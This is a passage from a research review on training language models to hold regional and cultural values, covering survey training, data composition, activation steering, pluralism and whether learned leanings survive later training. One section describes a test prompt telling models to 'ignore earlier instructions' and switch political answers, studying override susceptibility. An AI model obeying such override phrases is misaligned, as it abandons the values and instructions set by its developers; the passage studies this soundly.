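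Removing the biographies and leaving only the assigned values raised the strict success rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. The models may draw conclusions from a persona's country, religion and job that override the assigned values. But this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over all combinations of values, while the full set had more of some combinations than others. Moderates were harder for the models to portray, so a different share of moderates could explain part of the improvement.

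### Training on simulated dialogues

If surveys are too unlike ordinary use, developers could train models on conversations instead. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated nearly 290,000 dialogues in which people from ten East and Southeast Asian countries ask an assistant for practical help. In one, a Singaporean Chinese woman who works night shifts needs to arrange her mother's funeral rites in a small flat without disturbing the neighbours. She doesn't mention taboos such as wearing bright colours or playing loud music, so the assistant has to account for them unprompted.

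To produce training data, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini the hidden taboos and goals while it played the assistant. They kept 27,860 dialogues that a judge gave full marks and used them to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and SEA-LION v4.

Even on new dialogues of the same kind, the gains were small. Llama's average score for English dialogues rose from 3.03 to 3.10 out of 5. Its helpfulness score rose from 2.70 to 3.06, but its honesty score fell from 3.16 to 3.05. Honesty may have fallen because the model had learned to imitate a better-informed assistant without having that assistant's information.

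Tan and colleagues also evaluated the models on seven multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge, a format that did not appear in the training data. Average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.0% for Llama and from 48.8% to 49.3% for SEA-LION. On ten safety classification tests, average scores rose by 2.5 points for Llama and 0.8 points for SEA-LION. Tan and colleagues call the gains modest and treat them as a proof of feasibility.

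The experiment tests transfer because the training and test formats differ, but it compares each model only with the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GPT-5 mini's answers to ordinary, non-cultural questions might have produced similar gains. The experiment also measures transfer from conversation to test questions, whereas a developer who trains on survey answers needs transfer from those answers to conversation.

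## Why training may leave a model's underlying values in place

Survey training raises a model's survey scores more reliably than it changes the model's advice. In the GLOBE test, training on survey-based dilemmas did change default advice, but it moved the models for five very different countries in mostly the same direction. Researchers have offered explanations involving the training data, the order of the training stages, ethical training, links between values, and the gap between a model's replies and its preferences. "Underlying values" here means leanings that return when the prompt changes. None of the studies below trained a model on a country's survey answers and then looked inside it to see what had changed, so their evidence is indirect.

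### How much cultural material the training data contain

A model can't learn a region's values from data that hardly mention the region. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. They counted a sample as cultural if it involved facts about a culture, social behaviour, preferences or bias, or if it merely mentioned something like a local food or holiday.

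| Dataset | Use in training | Share of cultural samples |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | SFT, with prompts from a multilingual community | 68.0% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in the share of cultural samples after pretraining, although the share is higher in the preference data than in Dolci. Much of the drop comes from the subjects developers now favour. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the Dolci samples, and only 3.4% of the mathematics samples are cultural. But the share also falls within subjects, and in the humanities and arts it drops from 88% in pretraining to 49% in Dolci and 36% in the preference data.

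The comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers labelled whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining but only the user's requests for later stages. A long document is more likely to mention a place or a custom. Much of the cultural material is also factual, so a model could learn about festivals from it without learning what people think adult children owe their parents.

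Sahu and colleagues then tested whether more training on the cultural part would help. They took Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model that had already been through SFT, and trained it further on 474,800 cultural samples. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, the collection of stories about everyday behaviour, and fell by 0.8 points on everyday cultural knowledge and 5.0 points on mathematics.

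A second approach, which trained the pretrained version of Tiny Aya on all 3.1 million samples with the labels attached to the text, worked better. Compared with training on the same data without labels, it raised accuracy on NormAd from 65.4% to 73.4% and on a test of social bias from 41.3% to 47.3%, but lowered accuracy on cultural knowledge by 1.0 point. The labels also gave the subject, task, language and place, so the improvement may not come from the cultural labels in particular.

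Neither experiment tested data written by people in the region. The researchers built the dataset by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, so an English question about Thanksgiving would count as cultural in Hindi and Swahili too. The first result therefore shows that filtering a general dataset is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what would happen with locally written material.

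Missing data also can't explain why a model sometimes answers against a custom it has learned. In one test in *The Culture Within*, the prompt names a country and states a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts as soon as they receive them. Only 18.0% of a Llama model's free-text answers and 14.2% of a Gemma model's matched the documented custom. The researchers then blocked the models' access to the false sentence while they generated their answers. The figures rose to 58.0% and 66.5%, almost exactly the same as when the prompt contained no false norm, so the false sentence had overridden knowledge the models still had.

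Training could change this habit. After SFT on examples that included false norms, 85% to 93% of the answers matched the documented custom despite the false claim, even for countries outside the training data. The models could hardly have learned those countries' customs from the examples, so they had probably learned when to distrust the prompt. (The scores are higher than with no norm at all, perhaps because each false norm reverses the true one, so a model that spots the error can work out the right answer.)

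*The Culture Within* also compared each model's internal state with and without a country name in the prompt, for 75 countries. Naming the United States changed that state least in all three models, which suggests that they default to a roughly American setting when the prompt names no country. Country names that changed the internal state more also improved the answers more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

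### Whether later training changes more than style

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. Their main evidence was a model that answered well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. If the same were true of values, training on survey answers might teach a model how Egyptians fill in a questionnaire without changing the values behind its advice. But the hypothesis was about knowledge and abilities, so applying it to values needs separate evidence.

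The stance shifts that Bhatia and colleagues observed during SFT are evidence against a strong version of this idea, because they followed the training data. Among samples on the relevant topics, 72.3% of the chatbot conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. But a habit of staying neutral or agreeing is close to a matter of style, so these shifts alone don't settle the question.

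Their experiment with contrasting answers is more informative. For 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised a Llama model's probability of a supportive reply by 0.53. When the preferred replies opposed immigration, the stance the model had learned in SFT still limited the change, so it moved only part of the way and opposition did not become its main stance.

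An older reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changed the probability of support by at most 0.02 in either direction. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the stances shifted more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened it. A model's values may therefore survive later training partly because developers design that training to keep the model close to its starting point. Other features of a training method may also limit the change. SimPO has no such penalty but raised the probability of support by just 0.15, probably because it stops adjusting the model once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin.

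Later training can also change which parts of the world a model talks about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) put 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, to eight models in 24 languages and told the models to choose which place to discuss. About two thirds of the answers referred to a country where the prompt's language is official. In the rest, Japan and the United States came up most often. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often (2,893 times) than the United States (2,028 times).

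To find out where this comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, in English only. They measured how evenly each model's answers were spread over the places it mentioned, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Seven of the eight became less even after tuning. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while Gemma 2 9B rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. Six of the eight also mentioned more countries after tuning, even as answers generally became more concentrated on a few places.

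The OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes at several stages, show when the change happens:

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the concentration appeared during SFT, the same stage at which Tulu 3 lost much of its human-like disagreement. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models completed a sentence while the others answered a question. Choosing Japan as an example is also different from holding Japanese values. But the choice of country is part of a response's content, so the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that later training affects only style.

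These studies suggest a different explanation for why survey training has limited effects. General SFT, which uses large amounts of varied text, seems to set many of a model's leanings. Survey training then adds a small set of examples in a narrow format, often through an adapter. The model can fit those examples by learning only how to answer survey questions.

### When general ethics conflicts with local customs

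Developers also train assistants to behave ethically, which may make it harder for them to recognise that other places have different rules. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, looked for this conflict inside 12 models: six pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and an instruction-tuned version of each.

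A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Ramezani and Xu recorded the activations for sentences such as "I protected people" and "I beat up people", which people in the United States, Canada and Britain had written and labelled as right or wrong. They then used a simple classifier to find the direction in the activations that best separated the "right" sentences from the "wrong" ones. In the best case, the classifier sorted 82% of new sentences correctly.

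The researchers next gave the models NormAd stories based on customs in 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. They measured how far the activations for each story pointed in the "right" direction, and compared this with the model's tendency to reject the behaviour:

$$\text{rejection} = \log\frac{p(\text{no})}{p(\text{yes})}.$$

The table shows the correlation between the two for behaviour that is acceptable in the country concerned. A strongly negative correlation means the model tended to reject acceptable customs when they looked less "right" by its general standard.

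| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.295 | −0.286 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.302 | −0.545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.397 | −0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.498 | −0.696 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.095 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.045 | −0.274 |

The link was stronger after tuning in four of the six pairs. Across all the models, customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia fitted the "right" direction best, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa worst.

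However, the stories didn't name the country. In one, Emily visits her friend Nadia and gives her flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. Without the country, a model can do little more than apply a general standard, so some of the correlation is to be expected.

A second test avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions that name the culture. When asked whether Polish people smile a lot when they meet, a model answered that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact. According to the benchmark, they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact. Five of the six tuned models chose wrong answers that fitted the "right" direction significantly better than the correct answers they missed. The differences were small to moderate, from 0.13 to 0.51 standard deviations.

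Ramezani and Xu tested whether the direction affects the models' judgments by adding it to the activations while the models read the stories. In the two Llama 2 models they describe, this improved overall performance, by 20% in the smaller one. The models rejected acceptable customs less often but also approved unacceptable ones more often. The direction may therefore partly represent a general tendency to approve, which would improve the performance of any model that rejects too many customs.

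The study moderately supports the idea that a general ethical standard affects judgments of etiquette. It doesn't show that ethical training is the cause, because instruction tuning changes many things at once. The stories also mostly avoid moral disputes. The conflict might be stronger on subjects such as women's rights, where the country models in the GLOBE test hardly changed.

### Values that move together

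A model also might not store each value separately. If so, training it to match a country on religion could also change its answers about trust or free expression. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* tests for links between values in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It uses activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining.

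The researchers measured each model's values with their two-option dilemmas. In one, the survey question about the importance of religion became a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days off that staff can choose. The model had to support or oppose the plan. Instead of reading its written reply, the researchers took its raw scores for the letters A and B and calculated

$$P = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}},$$

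where $z_+$ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and $z_-$ is the score for the opposite one. They averaged $P$ over many dilemmas to place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

To steer the model, they had it read each dilemma twice, once followed by each option. The difference between the activations, averaged over $n$ dilemmas, gives a direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i^+ - a_i^-).$$

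They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations $h$ as it answered new dilemmas:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards secular or self-expressive answers, and a negative one pushes it the other way. The researchers found $v$ using dilemmas that named no country. They chose the four layers where steering worked best, and set $\alpha$ to bring the model as close as possible to Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam.

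Steering moved the models across the map, but rarely along one axis alone. The researchers measured the side effect with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{\text{size of the shift along the other axis}}{\text{size of the shift along the intended axis}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means no side effect, and a ratio of 1 means a side effect as large as the intended change. The average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a detailed country profile to the prompt reduced these averages to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74, respectively.

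The two axes are related among people too, with a correlation of 0.474 between countries in the survey data. The researchers suggest that the models reflect this pattern. That may explain why the links exist, but perhaps not how strong they are. If the axes have a similar spread, a country one unit more secular would on average be about half a unit more self-expressive, while steering moved the models by about three quarters of a unit.

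Links like these suggest that changing one value would have side effects on others, but they don't explain why values would stay in place. A developer who wanted a model to become more secular but no more self-expressive would have to correct an unintended change in self-expression. Training may not have the same side effects as steering, because steering pushes along a single direction, while training can adjust millions of parameters separately.

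The shifts from steering also levelled off as the steering strength $\alpha$ approached 0.5 or 0.6. When the researchers combined steering with a country profile, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%, and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0%. Still, the combination brought all three models closer to the human survey positions on average than either method alone.

### Preferences that a reply may conceal

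The same models looked more secular and self-expressive in the dilemmas than when they answered survey questions directly. One reason is that models often evade direct questions. When given a detailed country profile, Llama refused to answer 30% of them, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. Survey training could then change what a model will say without changing its preferences.

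Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, examined this in seven models using 864 survey questions and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models answered each question with no country named, as an average person from a given country, and as an observer predicting how such a person would answer. The researchers wrote prompts in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, and asked for either an answer alone or brief reasoning followed by an answer.

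The models' answers depended on all these choices. When models answered without reasoning, similarity between their English and local-language answers ranged from 66.5% for Mistral to 89.5% for GPT-4o-mini, where 100% means identical answers. Moving one step on a four-point question gives a similarity of 67%, so Mistral's average shift was equivalent to about one such step. Similarity between answers given as a person and predictions of that person's answers ranged from 79.2% to 91.4%. In the local languages, the models also grouped the Arabic-speaking countries together and lost distinctions they made in English.

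Reasoning usually moved the models' answers further from human answers. Llama 3.1's closeness to human answers fell from 75.8% to 68.8%, and that of Fanar, a model built for Arabic, fell from 73.0% to 66.8%. Of the seven models, only ALLaM, another Arabic model, improved, by half a point. Libovický, by contrast, had recommended asking for a justification, so the best way to question a model may depend on the model, the region and how researchers sample the answers.

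Zahraei and Asgari examined the probabilities that five models assigned to answer options when they declined to choose. They call it "logit leakage" when a model refuses although one option has a high probability, which they set at 75%. Without reasoning, the rate ranged from 5.9% for Llama 3.1 to 33.7% for Fanar. With reasoning, it ranged from 7.0% for ALLaM to 47.5% for Fanar. In these cases the model withheld an answer rather than stating the opposite of what it preferred.

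A high probability for one answer option does not necessarily reveal a truer value than the model's refusal does. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to starting a refusal, 1.6% to option A and 0.4% to option B. If a researcher compares only the two options, A gets 80%, which looks like a strong preference, but the model would choose A less than 2% of the time. The score $P$ in the steering study has the same weakness, because it ignores everything the model might say other than A or B.

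A preference for one option can also come from the format, as when older models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. The refusal and the probabilities both come from the same trained model, so there is no obvious reason to treat only one as its real view. Zahraei and Asgari accept that reading token probabilities as beliefs is contested. A hidden preference would matter more if it predicted the model's behaviour elsewhere, such as its advice to a user who hadn't asked for an opinion.

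### Whether more regional data would help

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if developers added more data from a region:

| Explanation | Likely effect of more regional data |
|---|---|
| Training data contain too little cultural material | It should help, especially if people in the region wrote it |
| Later training changes mainly style | It should help in pretraining, but do little if added at the end |
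| General ethical training conflicts with local customs | More facts about customs may not help, but local moral judgments might |
| Values are linked inside the model | It could move the model closer on one value and further away on another |
| Replies conceal preferences | It could improve the replies without changing the preferences |

Some evidence favours the first prediction. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which training on text in a culture's main language made models' answers fit that culture better. It also reports that DeepSeek filtered material with specifically American views out of V2's training data, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States. These results suggest that changing the data can change a model's cultural leanings.

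More text in a language doesn't reliably have this effect, though. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' language skills with their agreement with the WVS in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The two rose together in Google's Gemma models, but they had no consistent relationship across the three model families tested. In the Middle Eastern and North African study, neither Arabic model matched human answers as well as the general-purpose Llama 3.1. The models trained for Indian users also didn't lean towards Indian opinion.

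Who wrote the training data may matter as much as its quantity. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) finds that models' internal representations of cultures with little training text are less prone to cultural bias, probably because they contain so little information about those cultures. If so, adding text about such a country could introduce outsiders' stereotypes along with facts. From a thousand foreign travel guides to Ethiopia, a model would learn a lot about Ethiopian food and festivals, but not necessarily what Ethiopians would tell a daughter who wants to take a job in another city.

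## How to test whether regional alignment lasts

The right test depends on what the developer wants. Suppose a company trains an assistant on Nigerian survey answers, and the assistant's advice to users stays the same. That is a failure if the company wanted advice that most Nigerians would find sensible, but it may be the intended result if the company wanted a tool for predicting Nigerian opinion.

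### What a test should reward

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. None of the three requires a model to hold one region's values by default, although many developers of national models want this.

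The main argument for giving a model a region's values is that most users never name a country or ask for a perspective, so they get the model's default values. Yao and colleagues add that a user's own preferences can't settle what is appropriate when other people are involved, because that depends on shared expectations. For example, someone arranging a funeral in Kano needs to know what the relatives will expect. But a model with the majority's values may serve minorities badly, and somebody has to decide which values count as the region's.

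The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers that discover illegal content must stop it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. China had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

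The clause on socialist values also bans specific content, such as incitement to subversion or separatism. It doesn't mention divorce or casual sex, two of the subjects Haslett and colleagues tested. A model could therefore comply with the law and still answer the WVS like an American. Testing for compliance requires different questions from testing for agreement with the Chinese public.

Alternatively, a developer can keep one set of default values and train the model to represent other values accurately on request. The developer then has only one set of defaults to check for safety, and the model could report a harmful view without endorsing it. However, the defaults currently lean Western, and a user who doesn't know to ask for another perspective won't get one. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels such as nationality can encourage stereotypes.

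Matching the spread of opinion makes most sense for research, such as trying out a survey before paying for interviews. For advice it can be harmful, because a dangerous view held by 10% of people would appear in about 10% of replies. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) also points out that a user never sees the whole distribution. If 70% of Nigerians would tell a woman to accept a job in another city, three in ten women who asked a model that matched this split would get advice to refuse it, purely by chance.

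An Overton-style reply, which sets out both views and the reasons for them, would suit her better. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that ordinary alignment training already pushes models towards such replies. They find that much of the apparent loss of diversity occurs because the tuned model gives longer replies, each combining what the untuned model would have said across several. This can't explain why survey answers also become less varied, because the model has to pick one option in a survey.

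*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three forms of pluralism say too little about how societies organise and contest values. In a dispute over a marriage, for example, a list of opinions doesn't show whose opinion carries weight in the family. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more practical recommendation, which is to state how the model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. For the Nigerian assistant, that would give the following tests:

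| Aim | Prompt | Result that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hold values common in Nigeria | Names no country | Answers and advice move towards those of Nigerians |
| Keep one set of values and represent others | One version names Nigeria, another names no country | Accurate when Nigeria is named, unchanged otherwise |
| Match the spread of opinion | Names Nigeria | The percentages choosing each answer match, including minority views |

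### An audit in four layers

*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines four existing methods into an audit of Chinese and Western models.

The first layer uses 1,730 scenarios in which a moral conflict gets steadily worse, to see whether a model keeps the same priorities. Models from both regions gave consistent weight to caring for others, but differed more and more over respect for authority as the conflicts escalated. The second layer has models answer surveys while simulating a range of American and Chinese people. Mistral models were closer to the human answers than Llama 3 models. Their average divergence was 0.93 for the United States and 0.92 for China, compared with 1.28 and 1.35 for Llama 3. In both countries, the models represented people under 29 poorly.

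The other two layers are ways to improve a model's answers rather than tests. One is Cao and colleagues' training on answer percentages, described earlier. The other, MARK, predicts a respondent's personality type and uses it to infer their answer. With GPT-4o, MARK matched 38.1% of Americans' survey answers, against 37.0% for the best rival method, but its answers were further from the overall distribution (0.083 against 0.061). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Myers–Briggs, the personality theory behind MARK, has limited scientific support.

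The audit concludes that models' values are fundamentally unstable, but some of its evidence suggests stability. In an earlier dilemma study it draws on, models preferred truth to loyalty in 93% of cases, and the larger ones tended to keep their choice when told it would have bad consequences. Most of the audit's results come from previous papers on models from 2024 or before, and no single model was tested on all four layers. The audit therefore can't show whether a model that does well on surveys also has stable priorities in dilemmas. Its most useful check is the wrong-country prompt that Cao and colleagues used.

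### Whether a group has one answer

A test that scores a model against "the Nigerian answer" assumes that there is one. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, check this kind of assumption with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. For each subject, such as religion, they correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. They then calculate how much of the agreement a single shared pattern can explain:

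$$\text{VE} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the strength of the main pattern and the sum covers all the patterns in the data. Each respondent $n$ also gets a competence score $c_n$, which measures how closely their answers follow the main pattern. The consensus answer to question $m$ is an average weighted by these scores:

$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n},$$

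where $R_{nm}$ is respondent $n$'s answer. Suppose three people with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 answer 4, 4 and 1. The plain average is 3, but the consensus answer is 3.7, which rounds to 4. "Competence" here means only agreement with the group, so a well-informed dissenter would score low.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to 12 WVS topics and ten countries. They compared the people in each country with 60 simulated respondents, made by giving ten models six prompts each. The table shows three topics, averaged over Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. A positive number in the third column means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

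| Subject | Questions with the same consensus answer | Models' VE minus people's VE | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 | Models find the shared view but exaggerate the agreement |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 | Models agree on a view that people often don't share |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.305 | People share a view that the models fail to find |

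An average score would make the last two subjects look like similar failures, although they probably need different remedies. However, the simulated respondents come from ten different models, so the third column mostly measures whether the models agree with one another. It doesn't show whether any one model reproduces a country's spread of opinion.

The method is more useful for examining human data before a test. If Nigerians' answers on a subject share no clear pattern, the test should compare percentages or treat groups separately. Even a strong pattern should be checked, since people who all rate family highly and terrorism low will have correlated answers even if they disagree about everything else.

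### Whose values, in which situations

Surveys also can't show what Nigerians would advise in a particular case. The Re³Culture dataset is a good model for collecting this information. To build it, Yao and colleagues screened participants for long experience of the culture, using details such as nationality, language and years of residence. Participants then chose situations they considered important, distinctive and realistic for their culture. They ranked the values at stake, wrote a reply and listed responses to avoid, once from their own point of view and once for what their community expects.

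Ranking the values first lets researchers check the reply against the ranking. A language model judged 95.3% of the replies consistent with the participants' rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell only to 84.5%, so the judge is rather lenient and the exact order may matter little in many situations.

Re³Culture would exaggerate cultural differences if researchers used it to measure overall agreement, because participants chose questions partly for how differently they expected other cultures to answer. The set may also lack differences that models don't know about, because Yao and colleagues first removed questions on which language models playing different cultures gave similar answers. A Nigerian version should also include questions that weren't selected for expected disagreement.

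Comparing final answers may still not show which considerations led to them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measures how much weight models give to each piece of information in organisational decisions. In one field, models that weighed the information very differently reached similar accuracy. A researcher could write two versions of the case of the woman with the job offer, one where her parents are ill and one where they are healthy, then check whether the model's advice changes as much as Nigerians' advice does.

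### Fixing the test in advance

Researchers can analyse a cultural test in many ways and pick a favourable result. Two option orders, three scoring methods and two ways of handling refusals already give 12 possible analyses. If training had no effect and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The real figure would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still well above 5%.

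Pre-registering the design, as Khan and colleagues recommend, limits this risk. For a regional model, the plan should state the aim, questions, prompts, scoring method, treatment of refusals and how much of a gain must carry over to count as success. It should also list the groups to be analysed separately, so that nobody can later report only those that improved.

Pre-registration works less well for language models than for people, because a researcher can easily try hundreds of prompts before registering one. An outside group should therefore keep some of the questions secret until training is finished. Khan and colleagues also propose having people try to overturn the result by changing the test, which would catch weaknesses that the original team didn't think of.

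### Whether the change survives further training

Developers keep updating their models, and a later update could undo regional training. There seems to be no published study that trains a model on a country's values, updates it for an unrelated purpose such as coding, and then measures the values again.

The closest experiment uses American groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They used SFT to train 11 versions of a Llama model, with the Democratic share of the answers rising from 0% to 100%. Then they trained each version again on new mixtures and measured its lean as

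$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. A score of 0.5 means no lean.

A second round of SFT could remove the lean from every version, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and removing an extreme lean took a clear majority of opposing answers. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture removed the lean from certain versions. Values learned through SFT, which many of the cultural studies used, may therefore be easy to overwrite with more SFT. But the second round covered the same political questions as the first, so it provides little evidence about what a coding update would do.

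Models with the same lean also differed in how easily a prompt could override it. The researchers told Democratic-leaning models to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched answers on 14% of the questions where they had originally given the Democratic answer. Models that were neutral after the first stage and acquired the lean later switched on 39%.

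When tested with prompts, models that had changed from a Republican lean to a Democratic one switched only 2% of the time, so they looked the most stable. But when Liu and colleagues scaled down the weight changes from the final training stage, these models switched 59% of the time. Resistance to prompts is therefore poor evidence that values will last when the weights change, and a thorough test needs to include both prompts and weight changes.

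A model's leanings can also pass to another model. The researchers trained smaller models on a larger one's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions, none of them about opinions. The smaller models still picked up some of the larger one's political or religious leanings. A developer who uses a Nigerian assistant to train a smaller one may unintentionally pass on the Nigerian assistant's values.

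Other research is mixed on whether a model's values survive ordinary updates. Bhatia and colleagues found that values set during general SFT mostly survive standard preference training. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on factual material can cause sharp, unintended shifts in its values. Regional training usually comes late and uses little data, so its effects are probably more vulnerable to later updates than the model's general leanings are.

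Safety researchers already test whether safety training survives further fine-tuning, but regional alignment lacks this kind of test. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and trains a model on three tasks in all six possible orders. Researchers could do the same with a country-trained model and measure its values after every stage. They should also check whether lost values are easy to restore, because some apparent forgetting is recoverable, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026).

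### A combined procedure, with a worked example

These methods can be combined into one procedure. Suppose a developer has trained a model on Nigerian survey answers and wants it to hold values common in Nigeria even when a prompt doesn't mention the country, so no test prompt names it. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the most common Nigerian answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

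The developer first checks reliability by running both the original and the trained model several times, with different random seeds, option orders and instructions. The noise should be small compared with the gain from training. The noise-to-signal ratio described earlier doesn't measure this. If reversing the options moves the score by 10 points, a 12-point gain is weak evidence that training improved alignment.

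The next step is to set baselines. The original model scores 50% on the trained questions and the trained model scores 62%. Three comparisons help to interpret this gain:

- Most common answer: a rule that always gives the most common answer worldwide scores 60%, so the trained model is only slightly better than a rule that knows nothing about Nigeria.
- A neighbouring country: the developer trains a second copy of the model on answers from a nearby country, or the closest one with survey data. This copy gains 9 points on the Nigerian questions, so only 3 of the 12 points depend on using Nigerian data.
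- Human consistency: two random halves of the Nigerian sample have the same most common answer on 94% of questions, so a score much above 94% would be suspicious.

The developer then changes the wording, topic and task in turn. The share of the gain retained is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{gain on the changed test}}{\text{gain on the trained questions}}.$$

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Gain | Gain retained |
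|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 50% | 62% | 12 points | 100% |
| Same questions, reworded | 50% | 58% | 8 points | 67% |
| New topics | 52% | 55% | 3 points | 25% |
| Advice on the trained topics | 54% | 55% | 1 point | 8% |

*DiverValue-Bench* (2025) found a similar drop on real benchmarks. Training raised models' scores on its own test from about 27% to between 78% and 89%, but the gains on another preference benchmark were modest.

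Retaining 67% after rewording shows that the model learned more than the exact sentences it was trained on. It doesn't show that the model's values changed, because the model could have memorised an answer to each question regardless of wording. If retention had been close to zero, the model would most likely have memorised the wording.

The 3-point gain on new topics could mean that some Nigerian values carried over, or that the model learned how people generally use survey scales. If the copy trained on the other country's answers also gains 3 points, the second explanation is more likely. The developer should also look at each topic separately, since an average gain of 3 points could combine a gain of 9 on family with a loss of 3 on politics.

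The 1-point gain in advice is not evidence of change. Suppose the test has 400 dilemmas. On 22 of them, the trained model gives the usual Nigerian advice and the original model doesn't, and on 18 the original model gives it and the trained model doesn't. The difference is 4 dilemmas, or 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 4 points. At this rate of disagreement, the test would need about 3,800 dilemmas to distinguish a 1-point gain from zero.

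The result also doesn't prove that training failed to affect the model's advice. The original model may already have agreed with Nigerians on most dilemmas where their advice is clear, which would leave little room to improve. As with the value–action tests, the developer also needs advice from Nigerians on the same dilemmas. If the developer had wanted the model to keep one set of values and represent others on request, a gain of almost zero in unprompted advice would be good news. Success would then depend on how accurately the model answers when the prompt names Nigeria.

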